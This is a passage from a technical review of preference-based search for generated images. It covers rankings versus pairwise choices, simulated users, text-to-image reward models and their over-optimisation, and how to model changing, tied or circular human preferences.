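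This comparison is much fairer than one based on equal rounds, but it doesn't show that asking people to rank pictures works better than asking them to choose one. Four rankings of the best five from ten provide at most 60 bits, while 20 choices from nine pictures provide up to 63. The gallery therefore ended further from the target even though it may have collected slightly more information. As in the simulations, this is probably because GimmBO searched a more suitable space. A direct test would have people use GimmBO for the same length of time with either rankings or single choices.

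In a smaller test, closer to the search for a lawyer's face, Liu and colleagues replaced the style adapters with 25 adapters for features such as hair, glasses and expressions, and tried to match three faces five times each. The search succeeded in 67% of the runs. Such a search can reach only faces that the adapters can produce, but the numbers it adjusts correspond to features that people care about. A sparse prior would probably help less with a StyleGAN code, because its numbers usually don't correspond to such features.

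### When a richer question is worth the effort

The answer depends mostly on how long the person has to wait between questions. The next table combines the answer times from the GimmBO study with the maximum information in each answer. For a ranking, it assumes ten pictures on the screen, the most that GimmBO usually shows, and for a pair, it assumes five seconds per choice, as before. The last column adds a 12-second wait, assuming the program generates all the pictures for a round in parallel.

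| Question | Maximum bits | Answer time | Bits per minute, no wait | Bits per minute, 12 s wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two | 1.0 | 5 s | 12 | 3.5 |
| Best of nine | 3.2 | 10.6 s | 18 | 8.4 |
| Top five of ten | 14.9 | 50.5 s | 18 | 14 |

With no wait for images, ranking and picking the best of nine give about the same information per minute, and a pairwise comparison gives about a third less. With a 12-second wait, ranking gives about four times as much as a pairwise comparison and 1.7 times as much as picking the best of nine. There is therefore little need for rankings with a fast GAN on a phone, where swipes are also easier to fit on the screen. For a diffusion model that takes ten seconds or more per batch, ranking makes better use of the wait.

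These figures are maximums, and the real advantage of ranking is probably smaller. A person may easily pick the best picture in a set but be close to guessing when ordering the fourth and fifth. The model treats both answers as equally reliable unless its estimated values for the pictures are already close.

The problem gets worse late in a search. Rajagopalan and colleagues found that MultiBO sometimes stalled because all four pictures were about equally good or equally bad. Requiring a person to rank the best five of ten pictures at this stage could add 35 pairs that are mostly noise, and would take nearly a minute. GimmBO's results had mostly stopped improving by round 15, so the last five rounds took people about four minutes for little benefit.

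A program can avoid some of this by letting the person decide how many images to rank, as Tang and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion. The person can rank all five images of lawyers if they are clearly different, or pick just one if it shows a good face and the rest are poor. The softmax model handles both cases because its calculation stops after the last place the person filled in.

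## Simulated users and reward models in place of the person

Testing five search methods twenty times each takes a hundred sessions, which few people would complete. Researchers therefore often replace the person with a program. A simulated user answers the comparisons by a fixed rule, which makes testing a search inexpensive. A reward model is a network trained on many people's comparisons, and its scores can guide a search on behalf of a real person who has answered few or no questions.

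### A target image in place of a person

To simulate a user, researchers choose a target image $x^*$, and a program then picks whichever picture is closer to it. If $E$ is a network that turns an image into a list of features, the simulated preference function is

$$g_{\text{sim}}(x)=-\lVert E(x)-E(x^*)\rVert .$$

In the avatar simulation, Nakashima and colleagues used FaceNet for $E$. Another option is DreamSim, a network trained on people's judgements of which images look alike.

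A simulated user is a good test of whether a method can find a target that exists. The user's preference function is known, fixed and free of errors, so if the search fails, the search method is at fault. The simulated user also gives every method the same answers to the same questions, which no group of people could do.

Real sessions are harder than the avatar simulation, in which a perfect match was always available. A person may want something the generator can't make. In Chong et al.'s example, a search for purple hair ended with an image that neither matched the request nor looked like a human face. People can also get tired, change their target or start with only a vague idea of what a lawyer should look like, none of which the simulation included.

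### PrefGen: comparisons about attributes

A simulated user can also distinguish pictures that look identical to a person, so a search can seem far more precise in simulation than it would be with a real user. *PrefGen* (Helbling, Rozell and colleagues, 2023) provides an example. It edits a StyleGAN2 face by searching over a few attributes, such as age and head angle, instead of the latent code. A trained mapping converts the chosen attribute levels back into a code and is meant to preserve the identity of the face.

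PrefGen assumes that the person has one ideal combination of attribute levels, $v$, and tends to pick the face closer to it. If the chosen face has levels $v_+$ and the rejected one $v_-$, the probability of the answer is

$$P=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-k\,(\lVert v-v_-\rVert^2-\lVert v-v_+\rVert^2)\big)},$$

where a larger $k$ means more reliable answers. For example, let age run from 0 to 1 and compare faces at 0.3 and 0.7, with $k=10$. Someone whose ideal is 0.6 picks the older face 69% of the time, and someone whose ideal is 1 picks it 98% of the time. Choosing the older face therefore makes every ideal above 0.5 more probable and every ideal below it less probable.

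The program draws samples of $v$ that fit the answers so far and uses their average as its estimate. It then places the next two faces on opposite sides of that average, along the direction where the samples vary most. Each question splits the remaining possibilities roughly in half, as in the earlier age example but with several attributes at once.

Helbling and colleagues ran 20 simulated searches over age and head angle, with 30 questions each. The typical final error was less than 0.5% of an attribute's range. If the age range were 20 to 70 years, that would be under three months, a difference nobody could reliably see between two faces. The simulated user judged the attribute levels directly, so the test did not check whether people would see the intended difference in the pictures.

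Choosing the pairs gave a much more accurate estimate of the target than using random ones. After 30 random pairs, 5.7% of all attribute combinations were still closer to the target than the estimate was. That share fell to 0.15% when the program picked the best pair from a random sample of candidates, and to 0.003% when it constructed the pair directly.

Accuracy fell gradually when Helbling and colleagues added random errors to the answers. However, they refitted $k$ for each error level using about 1,000 simulated examples, which a program can't do for a new user. Independent random errors also don't account for fatigue or changes of mind. Helbling and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no real users.

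The attributes can also come from words. To get an "anger" direction, the program subtracts CLIP's representation of "a person with a neutral expression" from its representation of "a person with an angry expression". Someone looking for a lawyer could name the attributes that matter, such as age and sternness, and use comparisons to set how much of each they want. The search then has very few numbers to find, but it can't adjust any attribute the person forgot to name.

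### One function for many people

A reward model takes a picture $x$ and its prompt $c$ and returns a score $r(x,c)$. Training uses the Bradley–Terry model from earlier. If $x_w$ is the picture someone chose and $x_l$ the one they rejected, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, write the training loss as

$$\mathcal L=-\,\mathbb E\Big[\log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x_w,c)-r(x_l,c))}}\Big],$$

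averaged over all the comparisons in the dataset. A Gaussian process can be fitted to choices with the same formula, but here the answers come from thousands of people and the loss doesn't include who gave each one. If 70% of people prefer picture A to picture B, the loss is lowest when A's score is higher by $\ln(0.7/0.3)=0.85$. For anyone in the other 30%, the score puts the two pictures in the wrong order, and more data from the same population won't change that.

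A picture can even rank highest on average without being anyone's first choice. If one person wants a stern, older lawyer and another wants a cheerful young one, face B could rank highest because it is somewhere in between.

| | Face A (older, stern) | Face B (in between) | Face C (young, cheerful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person's value | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Second person's value | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Average value | 2 | 3 | 2 |
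| Fitted reward | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |

Under the logit model, the first person picks face B over face A 27% of the time, and the second does so 95% of the time. If both answer equally often, B wins 61% of these comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.45. B beats C by the same margin in the combined data, while A and C tie. A search that maximises the fitted reward therefore gives both people B, although each has a face they like more.

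The fitted reward favours B only because the answers contain errors, which show that the first person's preference for A over B is small. If both people answered without error, every pair would split evenly and all three faces would get the same score.

### From ImageReward to personalised models

The best-known early reward models, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, date from 2023. Researchers still use them, although newer models predict people's choices more accurately. According to *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026), ImageReward was trained on about 137,000 expert annotations and PickScore on about 500,000 crowd comparisons. *HPSv3* (2025) introduced a larger model built on a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. On its own test set it predicted 76.9% of human choices, a relative improvement of 19.3% over HPSv2 and 17.2% over PickScore. *HPSv3++* (2026) raised this to 86.7%,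 partly by adding 212,000 comparisons of images from a newer generator. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) probably has the largest recent dataset, with around 5 million votes on images from more than 100 generators.

These models can still be poor at checking what a picture contains. Su and colleagues tested them on image descriptions that differed only in where an object was. ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2 chose the right description 50% to 52% of the time, no better than guessing. HPSv3 scored 86%, but the vision-language model it started from scored 97%, so training on preferences made it worse at this task. In ordinary preference data, the two pictures often differ in both style and content, and a model can predict many choices from style alone. Su and colleagues improved their own model by adding pairs with the same image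 and different prompts, where style can't predict the right choice.

General reward models are not fitted to one person's taste. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images, with around 15 people rating each image. HPSv3, a general reward model, correctly ordered 67.7% of pairs by average rating but only 64.3% by individual people's ratings. The paper's personalised model, PAM∃LA, also uses a person's demographic details and earlier ratings. For people outside its training data, it correctly ordered 66.3% of individual pairs using 15 rated images.

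The gain of two points is small. On pairs where people disagreed, PAM∃LA was right 55% of the time for new people and 61% for people in its training data. A model with one score for everyone would get about 50%. Many pairs have nearly equal ratings, which is part of the difficulty. Accuracy rose to almost 80% when Maerten and colleagues left those pairs out.

*Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a method that requires no training for each new user. The method generates a written explanation of the user's earlier choices, then uses it to select which aspects of a new pair to judge.

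### Maximising a learned score

A search can use a reward model's gradient, which a person can't supply. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, leave the diffusion model unchanged and adjust only the noise it starts from and the noise it adds along the way. With $w$ for all of this noise, each step is

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha\,\nabla_w\, r(s(w)).$$

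This raised the average score on an automatic aesthetic scale from 5.4 to 7.2 in about three minutes of computing per image, and to 8.6 with more time. Generating random images for ten minutes and keeping the best gave 6.5.

A high score doesn't guarantee a good picture. When Tang and colleagues used the prompt "black duck" and maximised the picture's brightness, the duck was white after 50 steps. They trace this kind of failure to the noise. A vector of 16,000 independent numbers drawn from the standard bell curve almost always has a Euclidean length between 124 and 129. The diffusion model learned to process such noise, but gradient steps can produce a vector with the wrong length or with patterns that random noise wouldn't have. The model is unreliable on these vectors, and its pictures may no longer resemble anything it learned to make.

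To fix this, they penalize improbable noise. The program cuts the list into short pieces, checks whether the pieces have the average and covariance expected of random noise, and repeats this after shuffling the list. With the penalty, the score rose a little more slowly, but the animals were more likely to keep the colour named in the prompt.

The penalty can't correct a mistake in the reward model. Any search for the highest score partly selects for pictures that the model overrates. If people's liking and the model's errors were independent and normally distributed with the same spread, then on average half of the lead that the best-scoring of 100 pictures had over the average score would come from error, though people would still like that picture much more than the average one. The search does real damage when the model's errors grow with distance from the pictures it was trained on.

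Maerten and colleagues found such damage when people judged the images. A language model proposed 20 versions of a prompt, an image generator drew them, and a reward model picked the best as the basis for the next round, for up to five rounds. Six people then made 7,650 comparisons between the resulting images without knowing how each had been made.

| Image | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Optimised with PAM∃LA for the person judging | 1065 |
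| Optimised with PAM∃LA for someone else | 1038 |
| Not optimised | 1016 |
| Optimised with HPSv3 | 959 |
| Optimised with Q-Align, another general scorer | 922 |

On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the unoptimised image to the HPSv3 version about 58% of the time. Maerten and colleagues describe the general models' images as oversaturated and generic. Personalisation helped, but images made for the judge would beat images made for someone else only 54% of the time. All six people were in PAM∃LA's training data, so this is a favourable case for personalisation.

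A newer reward model might remain more reliable as a generator trains on it. *HPSv3++* reports that the standard deviation of HPSv3's scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82 during such training, while that of the new model's scores rose from 1.23 to 2.67. But HPSv3++ is deliberately trained to spread out its scores, so the wider spread alone doesn't show that it ranks the pictures correctly.

### MultiBO's runs with automatic scores

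Rajagopalan and colleagues compared a person's choices with automatic scores on the task of getting close to a chosen target image. In some runs, a score replaced the person in MultiBO, their search over attention warps. In others, a different method maximised the score. The ImageReward column serves as a check because none of these runs maximised ImageReward.

| Method | Guided by | Aesthetic score | CLIP similarity to target | LPIPS distance from target | ImageReward |
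|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise optimisation | Aesthetic score | 7.77 | 0.69 | 0.85 | −0.98 |
| MultiBO | Aesthetic score | 7.23 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Noise optimisation | PickScore | 6.20 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| DEMON | LPIPS to target | 6.22 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| MultiBO | CLIP similarity to target | 6.03 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| MultiBO | LPIPS to target | 6.17 | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| MultiBO | A person | 6.67 | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.89 |

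Noise optimisation reached the highest aesthetic score and the lowest similarity to the target. The low similarity is expected, because the method had no access to the target. ImageReward, which doesn't use the target either, also gave these images a very low score, which is better evidence of over-optimisation. Rajagopalan and colleagues describe the images as very poor.

The same aesthetic score did much less harm in MultiBO, probably because warps can't change a picture as freely as noise can. This limit also makes the similarity of 0.88 less impressive, since each search started from an image that already resembled the target, and a method that barely changed the picture would keep much of that similarity.

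The fairest comparison is with the three runs whose scores used the target. The person leads the best of these by only about 0.01 in CLIP similarity, compared with 0.24 over noise optimisation on the aesthetic score. Most of the 0.24 gap therefore comes from knowing the target.

It is still surprising that the person came out ahead on both measures, since a program that judges by LPIPS should end with a lower LPIPS distance than a person who judges by eye. Rajagopalan and colleagues conclude that people notice things these measures miss and can switch between overall content and local detail. People's judgements may also vary more smoothly across the warps, which would make them easier for a Gaussian process to learn. But with only three trials per target, a difference of 0.01 could easily be chance.

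The results of the two target-based MultiBO runs also depended on which measure the simulated user used. The run guided by CLIP ended with slightly higher CLIP similarity, while the run guided by LPIPS matched the details better.

### Starting from a reward model and correcting it

Reward models could reduce the number of questions without replacing the person. Rajagopalan and colleagues suggest this as future work for MultiBO. One way to do it is to write the objective as

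$$f(w)=\alpha\,r(s(w))+h(w),$$

where $h$ is the person's departure from the general score and has a Gaussian process prior with mean zero. The weight $\alpha$ sets how far the program trusts the reward model. Before the first question, the estimate is the general score. Each choice then changes $h$ for the two pictures compared and for similar ones.

The earlier example of one choice between two uncorrelated codes shows how quickly this can work. With no reward model, choosing $a$ over $b$ gave an estimated gap of 0.67. If the reward model had put $b$ ahead by 1, the gap $d$ would satisfy

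$$\frac{d+1}{2}=\frac{1}{1+e^{d}},$$

so $d=0$, and one contrary answer would cancel the reward model's lead. If the reward model had instead put $a$ ahead by 1, the same answer would widen the gap to 1.40.

Far from any picture the person has compared, $h$ stays near zero and the reward model determines the estimate. The search may therefore still propose a picture that the model badly overrates. The person can reject it, but doing so uses up a question, and someone with unusual taste could use much of a fifty-question session rejecting such pictures. Because $\alpha$ is only one number, the program could reduce this problem by fitting it to the person's answers and lowering it if the reward model keeps predicting them wrongly.

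Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, built and tested a related method, PAT. A network scores each picture on 50 visual dimensions, which summarise 512 attributes such as art style and mood. A person's reward is a weighted sum of these scores, and their weights are

$$\lambda_u=G+b_u,$$

where $G$ is shared by everyone and $b_u$ is the correction for user $u$. The program fits both to past comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model and penalises large corrections, so someone with few answers stays close to $G$.

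For example, suppose there are only two dimensions, warm colours and realism, and the shared weights are $G=(1,0.2)$. If one picture scores 0.8 higher than another on warmth and 0.1 higher on realism, these weights give it a 69% chance of being chosen. A user who dislikes warm colours might have a correction of $(-1.5,0)$, which lowers the chance to 41%.

Bai and colleagues tested this on 631 real users, holding back 50 comparisons from each. For people with 31 to 60 other comparisons, about as many as one search session provides, PAT predicted 77.1% of the held-back choices, compared with 69.3% for one set of weights for everyone, so personal corrections clearly help at this scale. The benefit of the shared starting point is less clear, because the alternative way of fitting personal weights, which predicted 76.4%, also pulled them towards a population average.

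Bai and colleagues then used noise optimisation to maximise each person's fitted reward. The resulting images beat ordinary images from the same generator in 63% of comparisons, and general quality scores hardly changed, so there was no obvious over-optimisation. However, the judge was another simulated user, the language model GPT-5.5, which received a profile of each person based on ten of their past choices. No real users judged the new images.

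PAT also learns a person's general taste from choices across many prompts. If someone likes muted colours and realistic skin, PAT could learn that and apply it to any portrait, but they still have to show through new comparisons that today they want a lawyer with round glasses.

Earlier data can also help a program judge which pictures are similar, without assuming which are better. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Optimization of High-Dimensional Outputs with Human Feedback*, learn a short list of numbers for each output that is detailed enough to reconstruct it and helps predict a person's judgements. They report a significant improvement over earlier methods. In an image search, this method would let each answer affect the estimates for pictures that look alike to the person, even if their latent codes are far apart.

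## When a person's choices do not fit a fixed preference function

The search methods described so far assume that a person's answers come from one preference function $g$ that stays the same throughout the session. The choice models allow for random errors, but not for a person who changes their mind, can't see a difference, dislikes both pictures, or prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

### When the pictures change what the person wants

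Some participants in Nakashima and colleagues' avatar study reported that comparing images changed their preferences. One wrote that a face completely unlike the previous ones "sparked a sort of inspiration" and changed what they wanted. Another wanted male avatars, wavered a little when women appeared, and then went back to wanting men. These comments come from a study of fourteen people, so they show that preferences can shift but not how often.

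A model with a fixed $g$ treats a change of mind as unreliability. Suppose a person picks face $a$ over face $b$ twice, then changes their mind and picks $b$ over $a$ twice. The fitted gap between the faces is exactly zero, as it would be for someone who can't tell them apart. If each answer instead loses half its weight with every new question, the logit model from the earlier worked example puts $b$ ahead by 0.59.

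Nakashima and colleagues suggest something similar as future work, giving older rewards less weight in the bandit rule that picks which direction to vary. If varying the glasses lost the first three comparisons and won the last three, the plain average reward would be 0.50. If each reward loses 20% of its weight each time a new one arrives, the average is 0.66, so the program would return to glasses sooner. But this changes only which direction the program varies. The Gaussian process for glasses would still give the three old rejections full weight, so it would need the same weighting.

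Nakashima and colleagues also say that their method already responds to changes in preference. It can adapt slowly, as new answers outnumber old ones. However, they didn't test this separately, and their simulated user had a fixed target.

Giving older answers less weight loses information, which is a problem when answers are scarce. If each answer loses 5% of its weight with every new question, fifty answers have the combined weight of only about 18 new ones. Old answers can also become correct again, as they did for the participant who went back to male avatars. A program that reduced the weights quickly would have discarded that participant's early answers just before then.

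Simulations in other fields support moderate forgetting. *Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (2024) tested ways of handling changing preferences in an interactive search with several objectives. Keeping only the latest answers gave worse results in every case. Keeping all answers seems to have worked well when the changes in preferences were small, while a rule that adapted its resets became more useful as the changes grew.

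A program also has to keep showing varied options, or the person's new preference may never affect an answer. *PREFER* (2026) describes a system that learns which aspects of a product a reader wants in a review summary. When a simulated reader's preference shifted from one aspect to another, the system adapted after a delay. The version that selected material partly at random recovered better, apparently because it relied less on its early choices. In *PEARL* (2026), about three quarters of simulated users gradually reversed their preferences and then kept the new ones. A method that explored during the change ended 3.6 points ahead of a greedy one.

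The same problem may occur in image searches. One avatar participant felt that the first image they selected almost determined everything that followed.

### What is the best image if the aim changes?

If a person's preferences change with each question, each question $t$ has its own preference function $g_t$, and these functions can have different best images. The obvious choice is to maximize the last one, $g_T$, because the person will use the image after the search ends.

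But $g_T$ can depend on what the program showed. Suppose someone starts out wanting a stern, older lawyer. One search shows only such faces and finds a very good one. Another happens to show a cheerful young lawyer, the person likes the idea, and the search finds a very good face of that kind. Each result may be the best by the person's preferences at the end of that search, but there is no single $g$ we can use to judge which search did better.

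This also limits what a test with a simulated user can measure. If the simulated user's target is the stern lawyer, the test counts the second search as a failure, even though some real participants were satisfied with an avatar that differed from their first idea. Before the search, over 75% of participants described the lawyer as being in their 40s, while their ideas of a teacher ranged from the 20s to the 60s. Nakashima and colleagues suggest that this flexibility may have made the teacher searches more efficient and satisfying.

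A program can at least check whether its final picture suits the person's current preferences by saving five questions for the end and using them to compare that picture with five earlier favourites. This would show whether the person has returned to an older idea, but not whether they would have preferred something they never saw.

### Pictures the person can't tell apart

Late in a search, when the pictures are almost equally good, a forced choice is close to a guess. This is one reason MultiBO could stall.

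Benavoli and Azzimonti illustrate this with simulated choices between room temperatures. When the simulated person could report no noticeable difference, they did so for two of the 19 pairs, 15°C against 19°C and 19°C against 21°C. When they had to choose and could make errors, they got exactly those two pairs wrong.

A choice model can include "no difference" as a third answer. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* does this by adding a threshold $\tau$ to Thurstone's model. The person picks a winner only if the difference between their two noisy impressions is larger than $\tau$. With $d=f(a)-f(b)$, the probabilities are

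$$P(a\succ b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\tau}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),\qquad P(b\succ a)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{-d-\tau}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

and "no difference" takes the rest. For $\sigma=1$ and $\tau=1$, this gives:

| True gap $d$ | $a$ is better | No difference | $b$ is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 52% | 24% |
| 1 | 50% | 42% | 8% |
| 2 | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| 3 | 92% | 8% | 0.2% |

"No difference" can be a more informative answer than a forced choice. For two uncorrelated codes, it reduces the uncertainty in the gap from ±1.41 to ±1.04, while a forced choice reduces it to ±1.17. *Top-k Ranking Bayesian Optimization* (2020) warns that ignoring ties makes a search less efficient. The Bradley–Terry model can include ties, and *Sequential Preference-Based Optimization* (2018) uses a version with a parameter that makes ties more likely for people who judge less precisely.

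A person may call two pictures a tie even if they value them slightly differently. For example, they may see no difference between pictures of lawyers aged 45 and 48, or 48 and 51, but clearly prefer 51 to 45. A program that gave tied pictures equal values would wrongly rate all three equally. The threshold model avoids this error because it treats a tie only as evidence against a large difference in value.

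*Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* tested its model on seven functions, with 30 runs each, where between 10% and 34% of random pairs would have been ties. Learning the tie threshold from the answers gave the lowest average error on all seven. On one function, the final shortfall was 0.020, compared with 0.031 when the threshold was fixed at zero. The older EUBO rule did best when there were no ties, and modelling ties began to matter when they made up roughly 10% of random pairs. The simulated answers came from the same three-answer model that the program was fitting, so a real person would probably benefit less.

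The rule for choosing questions also has to account for ties. With the same three-answer model but an ordinary upper confidence bound, the shortfall on that function was 0.047. The better rule avoids pairs that will probably tie as well as pairs with an obvious winner.

Three people also tried the method to adjust a machine that makes plant-based meat. Each answered "no difference" two to four times, and all were satisfied with the final settings. The trial had no comparison group, so it shows only that the method is practical.

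A phone interface might be able to detect near-ties without an extra button. Nakashima and colleagues propose using the time between an image appearing and the person swiping. A slow swipe could mean that the choice was difficult or that the person was distracted, so the program would need to treat it as weak evidence.

### Choosing between two bad images

A person can dislike both images and still see a clear difference between them, so a "no difference" button doesn't solve every problem with forced choices. One avatar participant wanted to be able to reject both images, because having to select one "led me in a completely different path". Another suggested skipping images that were far from what they wanted.

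The earlier example of one choice between two uncorrelated codes shows how this happens. Suppose both faces are much worse than average, but the person picks the slightly better one. The program still raises its estimate for similar faces, so an unseen face with a correlation of 0.5 with the winner gets an estimate of 0.17 ± 0.98. With $\beta=1$, the upper confidence bound is 1.15 for that face and 1.00 for an unrelated one, so the rule favours the face that resembles the bad winner. Comparing the winner with a decent face would soon correct this, but the program may first ask several questions about similar bad faces.

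A "neither" answer can give the program the missing information. One way to model it is to add an imaginary third option with a fixed value $c$, which represents a barely acceptable picture. The softmax formula then gives

$$P(\text{neither})=\frac{e^{c}}{e^{f(a)}+e^{f(b)}+e^{c}}.$$

If $c$ is 0, the prior average, one "neither" answer lowers the estimated values of both faces to −0.30. The estimate for the unseen face, which has a correlation of 0.5 with one of them, falls to −0.15, so the search moves away from both faces.

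With a small change, MultiBO could let a person reject every image. Its formula for picking several images from a set subtracts 1 in the denominator, which rules out picking none. Without that subtraction, the probability of picking none of four images is 6% if they all have a value of 0, and 60% if they all have a value of −2. Rajagopalan and colleagues don't describe an option to reject every image.

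A person's standard for "acceptable" probably rises as the pictures improve. Late in a search, they might reject a face they would have gladly accepted at the start. The program could let $c$ increase during the session. Alternatively, it could ask whether either new picture is better than the current favourite, which gives the answer a clearer meaning.

### A three-image cycle

A person can also have preferences that no set of values can represent, even if they never make a mistake. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) explains that this can happen when different aspects of the options decide different comparisons. For example, someone might rate three lawyers on age, expression and hair, and from each pair choose the one who is better on more of these.

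| | Age | Expression | Hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Face B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Face C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

A beats B on age and hair, B beats C on age and expression, and C beats A on expression and hair. A value function would need $f(A)>f(B)>f(C)>f(A)$, which is impossible.

If the three codes are equally correlated and the person answers each question once, a value-based model must give all three faces the same value. Relabelling A as B, B as C and C as A leaves the set of answers unchanged. The function $S$ that the program minimises has only one minimum, so the relabelling can't change the fitted values either. In terms of the weights, each face gains from one win and loses the same amount from one defeat, so every value is zero.

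Repeating the questions doesn't improve the predictions. Under the Laplace approximation, the standard deviation of the gap between any two faces falls from 1.07 after one round of the cycle to 0.49 after ten identical rounds. The estimate that the faces are equally good becomes more certain, and the program still predicts each answer at 50%, even though the person has answered each question the same way all ten times.

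Because real choices contain errors, we need a definition of transitivity that uses probabilities. Suppose $P(A\succ B)$ and $P(B\succ C)$ are both at least one half. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* distinguishes three conditions:

- Weak stochastic transitivity: $P(A\succ C)$ is at least one half.
- Moderate stochastic transitivity: $P(A\succ C)$ is at least the smaller of the other two probabilities.
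- Strong stochastic transitivity: $P(A\succ C)$ is at least the larger of the two.

If the first two probabilities are 70% and 80%, the three conditions require the third to be at least 50%, 70% and 80%, respectively. The Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models always satisfy the strong condition, and here the Bradley–Terry model gives 90%. The person in the table violates even the weak condition, since they never choose A over C.

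### How often do people contradict themselves?

A single cycle in a person's answers can arise by chance, so it doesn't show that their preferences are circular. If three pictures are equally good and the person guesses, their answers form a cycle a quarter of the time. Even if the person has a 70% chance of picking A over B and a 70% chance of picking B over C, the logit model predicts a cycle in 15% of cases.

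To measure consistency, researchers can ask about every pair in a set of $n$ pictures and count the circular triples. *The Effects of Object Shape, Fidelity, Color, and Luminance on Depth Perception* (2020) uses

$$c=\frac{n(n^2-1)}{24}-\frac12\sum_i\Big(p_i-\frac{n-1}{2}\Big)^2,\qquad \zeta=1-\frac{24c}{n^3-4n},$$

where $p_i$ is the number of times picture $i$ wins and $c$ is now the number of circular triples. The formula for $\zeta$ applies when $n$ is even. A $\zeta$ of 1 means there are no cycles.

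For example, comparing every pair of six pictures takes 15 comparisons. If the pictures win 5, 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 times, there are three circular triples out of a maximum of eight, so $\zeta=0.63$. Guessing would produce five circular triples on average, with $\zeta=0.38$, so a score well above zero can still be poor. *From Top-Right to User-Right* (2024), a study of where people prefer labels on maps, lists incompetence, changes in attention and very similar options as possible causes of inconsistency. The last two are likely in a long image search.

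An ordinary session may not show whether a person's choices form a cycle. In the swipe interface, the person compares picture 1 with 2, 2 with 3 and 3 with 4, but never 1 with 3 unless a picture returns. In GimmBO, a single ranking cannot contain a cycle. Liu and colleagues assume that people's rankings are transitive and leave the question of how often this is false to future work. Since GimmBO shows some earlier pictures again, researchers could partly test the assumption by checking whether people reverse their earlier rankings.

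Context can also change a person's choice. In the face-rating experiment by Huang and colleagues, an attractive face made the next one seem less attractive. In a swipe interface, the person always compares a visible picture with one they have to remember, so even a small bias towards the visible one could add up. If all the pictures were equally good but the visible one won 60% of the time, the fitted values would tend to rise throughout the session. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* doesn't model such order effects. A program could estimate the bias by repeating some pairs in the opposite order.

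### Models without a single value

A more flexible model gives each pair its own strength of preference. *Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) splits these strengths into a part that comes from values and a cyclic part. Suppose the strengths, in log-odds, are 1.5 for A over B, 0.9 for B over C and 0.6 for C over A. They add up to 3 around the cycle, whereas differences between values would add up to 0. Subtracting a third of that total from each strength leaves 0.5, −0.1 and −0.4, which correspond to values of 0.3 for A, −0.2 for B and −0.1 for C. The value part ranks C above B, although the person prefers B to C.

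For an image search, the model also has to predict preferences between unseen pictures. The duel model of González and colleagues can do this. Benavoli and Azzimonti describe another version, which uses a Gaussian process over pairs with the kernel

$$k\big((a,b),(a',b')\big)=k(a,a')\,k(b,b')-k(a,b')\,k(b,a').$$

This guarantees that the preference for $a$ over $b$ is the exact opposite of the preference for $b$ over $a$, but it doesn't require transitivity.

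The extra flexibility makes each answer less useful. With three uncorrelated pictures, an ordinary value model gives the strengths of "A over B" and "A over C" a correlation of 0.5, so a win for A over B also suggests that A will beat C. Under the new kernel, the correlation is zero. An answer helps predict another comparison only if both pictures in that comparison resemble those in the original pair. This is a serious disadvantage with fifty questions, especially in a swipe interface, where the person never compares most pairs directly.

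Benavoli and Azzimonti argue that it is usually more accurate to model the causes of inconsistency, such as noise, small differences or several competing criteria. In their model with several criteria, a person prefers $a$ to $b$ only if $a$ is better on all of them, and otherwise reports a conflict. If $a$ has a 90% chance of seeming better on age and a 20% chance on expression, $a$ wins 18% of the time, $b$ wins 8% of the time, and the person reports a conflict the other 74%. These reports show when the person is torn, which a forced choice would hide. However, the program has to fit several functions instead of one, so this is probably practical only in a small subspace.

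### Does the search need a true preference function?

There is a good case for keeping a single $g$. Standard choice models already allow for some contradictory answers. If a person's answers form a cycle, a model that assumes no errors has no solution, but Benavoli and Azzimonti point out that the probit model still gives a well-defined result. In the three-face cycle, treating the faces as equally good may be a reasonable basis for a search, since no face beats both others.

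This defence works less well for errors that all push in the same direction. Random mistakes tend to cancel out over many answers, but a lasting change of mind or a bias towards the visible picture doesn't. More answers can then narrow the program's estimate around the wrong values.

The person also needs only a picture they like, and a program can find one without learning their preferences accurately. But satisfaction alone is weak evidence that the search worked. One avatar participant saw only random pictures and still stopped because a face was close to the one they had described beforehand.
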